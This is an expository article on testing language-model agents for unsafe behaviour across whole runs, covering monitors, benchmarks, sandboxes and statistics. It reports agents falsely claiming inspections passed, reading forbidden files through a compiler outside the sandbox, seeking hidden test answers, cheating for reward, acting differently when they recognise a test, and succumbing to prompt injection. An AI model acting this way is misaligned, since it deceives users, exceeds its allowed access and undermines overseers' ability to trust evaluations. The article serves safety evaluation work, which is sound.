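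In the main test, each run lasted at most four turns, and GPT-5.4 judged each run as a whole. It rated 47.1% of runs unsafe on average. A simple program also recorded whether the agent had called any tool the scenario defined as unsafe. The program and the model judges agreed on 81% to 85% of runs. In scenarios about human oversight, the judges found more unsafe runs than the program because an agent can ignore a correction or leave out records without calling an unsafe tool.

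For the longer test, the researchers ran the same 180 scenarios on five models with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, keeping everything else the same.

| Category | Unsafe runs, up to 4 turns | Unsafe runs, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 categories | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All scenarios | 43.3% | 49.4% |

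*Long-horizon instability* means that small errors build up over several steps and the agent carries on without checking them. When runs were longer, the number of unsafe runs in this category rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. The reported significance level implies that six scenarios went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way. *Objective drift*, in which the agent gradually replaces the user's goal with another, did not become more common, though the researchers had expected it to.

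More turns also give the other model more chances to apply pressure, so the rise need not come from accumulated errors. The rate rose from 43.3% after four turns to 49.4% after ten. If the risk had been the same at every turn, it would have reached about 76%. Agents that behaved safely for four turns therefore mostly continued to do so, although some runs ended before reaching the limit. This resembles the declining risk of failure that Hamilton found for ordinary tasks.

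The labels are reasonably reliable but far from exact. Four students with a background in AI checked 160 of the four-turn runs in pairs. Pair members agreed with each other on 80% of runs, about as often as an individual student agreed with GPT-5.4 (78%). Jia and colleagues also report that the first unsafe act came within two turns in 55% of the 170 unsafe runs they analyzed closely, which isn't especially early when a run has at most four turns.

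### Recognizing danger in time

A guard that reads the history still has to recognize danger while there is time to act. Several benchmarks test this ability by measuring how well a model judges recordings of finished runs. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) caution in *ATBench* that such scores do not show how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which nobody attacks the agent and the danger comes from its own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong person because it did not confirm the recipient. The benchmark has 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. Models wrote most of them by adding one to three errors to safe runs. Three people reviewed each candidate, and the researchers kept only runs that all three accepted. This makes the labels cleaner but probably leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a real guard would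 meet.

The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest at judging whole runs. Each result is an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is lower when the model misses dangers or raises false alarms.

| Question about a finished run | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run unsafe? | 80 | 91 |
| Which steps were risky, to within three steps? | 59 | 90 |
| Which steps, and which of five kinds of error? | 46 | 82 |

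The researchers then cut the unsafe runs off just after the first risky action and mixed them with parts of safe runs. Sonnet scored 64 at telling them apart. The published figures imply that it recognized about 87% of the unsafe runs when it could read them to the end, but only about 40% when they were cut short. Its false alarms also fell, from about 24% to 6.5%, so part of the drop came from Sonnet being less ready to call any run unsafe. The rest of the drop suggests that it often relied on later mistakes or on the consequences of the first one.

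Sun and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. In their benchmark, PASTABench, a monitor reads each turn of a run in order, along with everything before it, and can stop the run at any turn. Each of the 1,139 runs has a turn where danger first shows and a later turn where the harm would become irreversible. For example, a laboratory device might first show rising pressure and later reach the point of damage. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled these turns, and human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the labels.

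The best monitor, GPT-4o, stopped 40.7% of runs between the two turns and named the right kind of risk. It stopped 31.1% too early and 0.7% too late. In most of the remaining runs, it seems to have stopped in time but named the wrong risk. On average, the 16 models stopped 46.6% of runs too early. Some monitors apparently reacted to single words. When the researchers replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops shifted into the right period, compared with 27 of QwQ-32B's.

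Counting how often a monitor has to decide helps reconcile the two benchmarks. In HINTBench, a monitor makes one judgment per recording, whereas in PASTABench it can raise a false alarm at every turn. If each decision had a 6.5% false-alarm rate and decisions were independent, a monitor would stop about half of all harmless runs within ten turns. Successive decisions are not independent, because the monitor rereads mostly the same history, but even a low error rate per decision can end many runs if one alarm is enough to stop a run. Auto mode reduces this problem by blocking a single action and letting the agent continue.

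Longer recordings are not always harder to judge. *AgentDoG2* introduces ATBench-Pro, 1,000 synthetic runs averaging 49 tool calls each, compared with about three in ATBench and two in an older benchmark, R-Judge. Human experts checked ATBench-Pro's labels.

| Model | R-Judge | ATBench | ATBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 94.9% | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.7% | 59.2% | 76.3% |
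| GLM-5.3 | 87.9% | 76.6% | 83.4% |

GPT-6.1-Sol's accuracy fell steadily as the runs got longer. About 60% of the runs in ATBench-Pro are safe, so a model that labeled every run safe would have been almost as accurate there. But the other two models did better on ATBench-Pro than on ATBench, so the kind of danger and how it appears in the run must matter as well as the length.

### Judging an action and taking it

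The tests on recordings ask a model to judge actions that someone else has taken. A model could do well on them and still act badly as an agent. For example, if a tester asks whether an agent should close the building permit with the pending fire inspection, the model might correctly say no, but close the permit itself during a run after several turns of pressure to finish.

Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the agent opened the original records at the first turn, which showed that the inspection was still pending. At the third turn, when pressed to let the paperwork proceed, the agent closed the permit and stated that all inspections had passed.

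The agent took the action even though it had the evidence. The run does not show whether it would have judged the action correctly if asked. A separate guard has no task to finish, so even one built on the same model might block an action that the agent would take.

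## How to evaluate a language model agent over whole runs

To measure how often an agent would close the building permit during a real job, a tester has to give it the job many times and follow each run to the end. Asking the model whether the permit should stay open does not show this. Before the first run, the tester has to make several decisions that determine how informative the test will be.

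### Decide what counts as a violation

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, build each test case from three parts: a concrete violation, a starting state, and a short program called a verifier that checks whether the violation happened. The violation must be more specific than "the agent leaks data". For instance, a general worry about leaks from a code-hosting service becomes the exposure of a repository's protected credentials. For the expense-report agent, the violation might be that someone outside the firm can open a file with the staff's bank details.

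Feng and colleagues object that many tests treat an unsafe request, an attempted action or a statement of intent as if the harm had happened. An agent that emails the bank details to an address that doesn't exist has harmed nobody, but it may do harm next time, so it is useful to count both attempts and actual harm, as long as the tester keeps them separate. The two counts can be very different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model tried to get hold of answers or hidden tests in about 20% of training episodes on one set of tasks. On a large family of coding tasks, it earned a reward by cheating in only about 0.06% of training episodes. The two sets of tasks may not be the same, and Anthropic notes that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

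The tester should also fix a severity scale before seeing any results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, combines frequency and severity in one safety score. For most of the agents, the published figures fit the formula

safety = 1 − violation rate × average severity,

where severity runs from 0 to 1. On that reading, one agent broke a rule 6% of the time with an average severity of 0.53, and its safety score is still 0.97. An agent that did the worst possible thing in 3% of runs would also score 0.97, and so would one that did something minor (severity 0.1) in 30% of runs. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity keeps those two apart. This step needs hardly any computing, but it takes time from people who know the job well.

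### Take the length of a run from real use

Testers can use logs of real sessions to see how many steps they take. The whole distribution of lengths matters more than the average, because a few long sessions may contain most of the violations. Qi and colleagues also recommend making runs longer than usual and including cases where the harm appears some steps after the action that caused it.

Some failures appear only in long runs. When an agent's context fills up, the software around it often replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. Suppose the user's first message said not to contact the accountant, and the summary leaves that out. An evaluation can catch this problem only if the run is long enough to trigger compaction. Anthropic simulates compaction in its automated audit, but it lists very long runs among the audit's blind spots.

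The cost of a run grows at least in proportion to its length, and long runs are also the most likely to be missing from the results. In a pilot study by Khanal and colleagues, models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rate by up to 15%. Testers should therefore report how many of the planned runs of each length finished.

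### Let the agent act in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the systems the agent works with. Khanal and colleagues gave every run a fresh copy of the task's files, so no run could affect the next. Feng and colleagues recorded the commands that set up each starting state and replayed them, so an inbox or a pending payment was in the same condition at the start of every run.

Building the sandbox is probably the most laborious step, because someone has to create a convincing mailbox and accounting system.

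Flaws in a sandbox can make agents look better or worse than they are. Princeton researchers checked their setup for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant questions, and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, tell from file paths which benchmark they were taking, and look up the answers online. The agents also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing.

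The tester also has to check that the agent cannot get out of its sandbox. An outside partner that tested Fable 5.1 let the model send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it was not supposed to access. Complete logs make it possible to search for other such cases, and when the partner searched further, it found that the older Fable 5 had done the same thing.

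### Score the run and note when it first went wrong

Feng and colleagues' verifiers check the final state and the log of the agent's actions, rather than relying on the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent shares the folder at step 60 and makes it private again at step 80, the final state will look correct, and only the log will show that the accountant could have read the file in between. Qi and colleagues advise using programs to check hard rules and language model judges for less clear-cut questions of risk.

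The main result is the run-level violation rate. The tester should also record the step of the first violation, and when and why each run ended. This takes little extra work if the verifier can check the log step by step.

It is harder to date a failure that breaks no particular rule. Khanal and colleagues tried to detect the moment when an agent stops making sense, which they call a meltdown, from the mix of tools in its last five actions. Their measure is entropy,

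H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where p is each tool's share of the five actions. H is 0 if all five use the same tool and about 1.6 if all five are different. A meltdown begins when H passes a threshold after a sudden rise. But an agent that repeats one useless command has an entropy of 0, so this method would miss it, while a capable agent that switches tools for good reasons could set it off. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to their more ambitious strategies, but some of it could be false alarms.

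### An invented example with 200 runs

The figures in this example are invented. The firm tests its expense-report agent in 200 runs of 100 steps each, with different receipts each time. Of the agent's 20,000 actions, 200 (1%) are unsafe. All 200 fall within 16 runs, so the run-level violation rate is 8%. If unsafe actions were independent, about 63% of runs would contain at least one.

The log shows when each of those 16 runs first went wrong:

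| Steps | Clean runs at the start | First violations | Risk in this quarter | Share of all runs still clean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 26–50 | 198 | 2 | 1.0% | 98% |
| 51–75 | 196 | 4 | 2.0% | 96% |
| 76–100 | 192 | 8 | 4.2% | 92% |

The risk in each quarter is the number of first violations divided by the number of runs that were still clean when the quarter began. The last column is a *survival curve*. Its value at the end of any quarter is the product of the chances of staying clean in each quarter so far:

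S = (1 − 2/200) × (1 − 2/198) × (1 − 4/196) × (1 − 8/192) = 0.92.

A test that stopped after 25 steps would have found a risk of 1%. Assuming the same risk in each quarter of the job would give a prediction of 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%, for the full job, half the observed rate. More 25-step runs would not correct this prediction, because they would only estimate the first quarter's risk more precisely.

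The firm can also use the curve to estimate the violation rate for its own mix of job lengths. If 80% of its real jobs take 25 steps and 20% take 100, about 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4% of jobs contain a violation, and two thirds of those are 100-step jobs. This assumes that a 25-step job is as risky as the first 25 steps of a 100-step job.

The 1% average combines a low rate of unsafe actions before a run's first violation with a much higher rate after it. If first violations come halfway through their quarter on average, a clean run has about a 0.08% chance of going wrong at each step. After a first violation, about a third of the remaining steps are unsafe. Stopping every run at its first violation would prevent 184 of the 200 unsafe actions, but 16 runs would still contain one. If one violation is enough to do serious harm, the developer has to prevent the first one.

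The risk may rise because something builds up during the run, such as a long context or the agent's own mistakes, or because the last quarter of an expense report contains the riskiest work, such as emailing colleagues and submitting the form. To tell these explanations apart, the developer can give a fresh agent only the last 25 steps, starting from a correct spreadsheet. If the risk is still about 4%, the work itself is probably the cause. If it falls to 1%, splitting the job into four fresh sessions might reduce the total risk from 8% to about 4%.

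However, only 16 runs were affected, so the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is wide, at about 5% to 13%. In 12 of those 16 runs, the first violation came in the second half, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time even if the risk were constant throughout the run. If 400 runs showed the same pattern, that chance would be below 1%.

Real runs also end at different steps. Suppose 96 of the 196 runs that were clean at step 50 had finished the job there. Only 100 clean runs would then have entered the third quarter, so four first violations among them would mean a risk of 4% instead of 2%. Runs that a guard or a person stopped need separate treatment because they were probably riskier than the rest, like the drives that safety drivers interrupt.

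### Start some runs from a mistake

When an agent rarely makes mistakes, the tester has few chances to see how it responds to them. The tester can create more chances by starting runs from states that already contain a mistake. In the example, the firm could save the state just after each of the 16 first violations and restart the agent ten times from each. These 160 short runs would show how often the agent notices the problem, repairs it and tells the user.

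The flaw can be in the files, the agent's history, or both. Suppose the spreadsheet contains 1,450 instead of 14.50, and the history shows a colleague typing the figure in half of the runs and the agent typing it in the other half. If the agent corrects the colleague's mistake but builds on its own mistake, its history is affecting its judgment, as in the running-sum experiment with edited answers. If it corrects neither, it probably isn't checking the figures.

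These runs take little compute because they skip the steps before the mistake. Their results should not count toward the main violation rate, because the tester chose the starting states, which occur less often in ordinary work. Qi and colleagues likewise advise against averaging stress tests with ordinary ones. Testers need to replace the saved states when the agent changes, as they do the labeled states in a DAgger-style test.

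### When a score for single steps is enough

Some rules, such as never running unapproved code, must hold at every step. For these, Qi and colleagues recommend counting violations by step and showing where they occur and which tools or actions trigger them. If 150 of the firm's 200 unsafe actions involved the file-sharing tool, the developer would know to check that tool first. The first unsafe action in each run is usually a better guide to the cause than the total number of unsafe actions, because it may have led to many of the later ones.

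Single-step tests are also useful for rare situations. Suppose an agent gets the chance to overwrite a live database in one run out of 200 and takes it 10% of the time. A tester would need 2,000 whole runs on average to see one overwrite. If the tester instead saves the state just before the choice and presents it to the agent 100 times, about ten overwrites should appear. The tester still has to measure from whole runs how often the chance arises (0.5%), and multiplying that by 10% gives an estimate that the agent overwrites the database in 0.05% of runs.

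Developers also need a way to compare similar versions of an agent without doing whole runs every time. A step-level score can do this if it has already matched closed-loop results for that kind of model, as prediction loss did for Waymo's models of different sizes. A developer might test half a dozen versions with both the step score and whole runs, then check whether the two rankings agree. The developer needs to repeat this check after changing the training method, because the new method may raise the step score without improving performance over whole runs.

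### Objections to whole-run testing

Whole-run tests cost more than single-step tests, but the computing can be cheap. Khanal and colleagues estimate that each run cost about half a cent and that their study of more than 23,000 runs cost $80 to $120. They used open-weight models and limited the length of each run, so long runs with the most expensive models would cost far more. Building realistic tasks and verifiers also takes human work, which does not get cheaper the way computing does.

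The results are also noisy. If a new version of the expense-report agent cut the true violation rate from 8% to 4%, the firm would need about 550 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating a few tasks many times can't fully replace testing more tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at shop tasks and in all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time, so some tasks are evidently much easier for the model than others. If all 16 of the firm's affected runs had come from 2 of 20 repeated tasks, the 8% would depend heavily on which tasks the firm happened to pick.

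A sandbox never fully matches real use. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit scenarios do not follow the distribution of real deployments and that flaws in its sandboxes can reveal to the model that it is being tested. It starts scenarios from real sessions only sparingly, partly because a record produced by one model is out of distribution for another. Starting from another model's record therefore brings back some of the distribution shift that whole-run tests are supposed to avoid.

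A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

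If the agent in the invented example recognized 43% of the 200 runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, the 16 violations would have come from the other 114 runs, a rate of 14% instead of 8%. This calculation assumes that recognition always makes the agent safer and that the remaining runs are typical of real use. Longer runs may make the problem worse by giving the model more clues that it is being tested. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, most of the longer coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned.

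Finally, judges make mistakes about long records. Suppose a language model judge detects 80% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On the firm's 200 runs, it would flag about 13 unsafe runs and 9 safe ones, for an apparent violation rate of 11%. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.08.

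Estimating those error rates requires a sample of human-labeled runs with enough unsafe ones. The runs should also come from the agent under test, because judges may grade some agents more leniently than others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more generously when told that Claude had written them.

### What developers and evaluators count

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results in several units. Some of its figures come from tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. The prompt injection results in this table are for the model without extra safeguards that check for such attacks.

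| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack attempts on a coding agent | 9.26% succeeded |
| Coding scenarios | 31 of 40 had at least one successful attempt |
| Attack attempts on an agent operating a desktop | 0.07% succeeded (2 of 2,800) |
| Desktop scenarios | 2 of 14 had at least one successful attempt |
| Monitored completions inside Anthropic | Under 0.01% worked around a restriction |

The two successful desktop attacks amount to 0.07% of attempts but 14% of scenarios. The first figure applies when an attacker gets one try, and the second when the attacker can keep trying. The share of ordinary sessions that end in harm also depends on how often people attack the agent, so neither figure measures it.

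Successful attacks on the coding agent were clustered in some of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had an independent 9.26% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them. The result also applies to a system of several models. A safety classifier sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testers therefore need to record the version of every component, as Qi and colleagues recommend, not just the model's name.

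The figure for monitored completions is closer to a per-step rate. If a completion is a single response and a session contains 100 of them, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that almost 1% of sessions are affected.

Anthropic's behavioral audit covers longer interactions. In about 4,100 investigations per model, another model probes the one being tested, and a judge scores the tested model's behavior on several dozen measures. Anthropic publishes average scores and says they are mainly useful for comparing models.

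Feng and colleagues count completed violations. They tested four widely used agent systems, including Codex and Claude Code. When the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results, attacks succeeded 93.9% of the time on average. The test is severe, so this figure does not estimate how often the agents cause harm when nobody attacks them.

Princeton's measures are broader. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the paper behind the tracker, divides reliability into four parts:

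- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, which the researchers corrected after four outside readers pointed out the error. An agent that always fails scores 1, which helps explain why the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest consistency of outcome. Evaluators therefore need to read the score alongside accuracy.

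The tracker's overall reliability score matches the average of its consistency, robustness and predictability scores, so it does not seem to include safety. According to Princeton's researchers, reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily. The newest models break fewer rules, but severe violations persist, most commonly wrong charges and refunds. The researchers recommend repeating each task, varying its wording and conditions, and retesting at regular intervals.

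Qi and colleagues want violations reported both by step and by run, but they would base release decisions in high-risk fields mainly on whole runs. Their rule of thumb for safety-critical uses is that fewer than 0.1% of runs on high-risk scenarios should end in catastrophe. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe to support that claim with 95% confidence. Anthropic's audit includes more investigations than that, but they cover about 2,100 scenario descriptions, so any particular danger gets far fewer. Anthropic says some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well.
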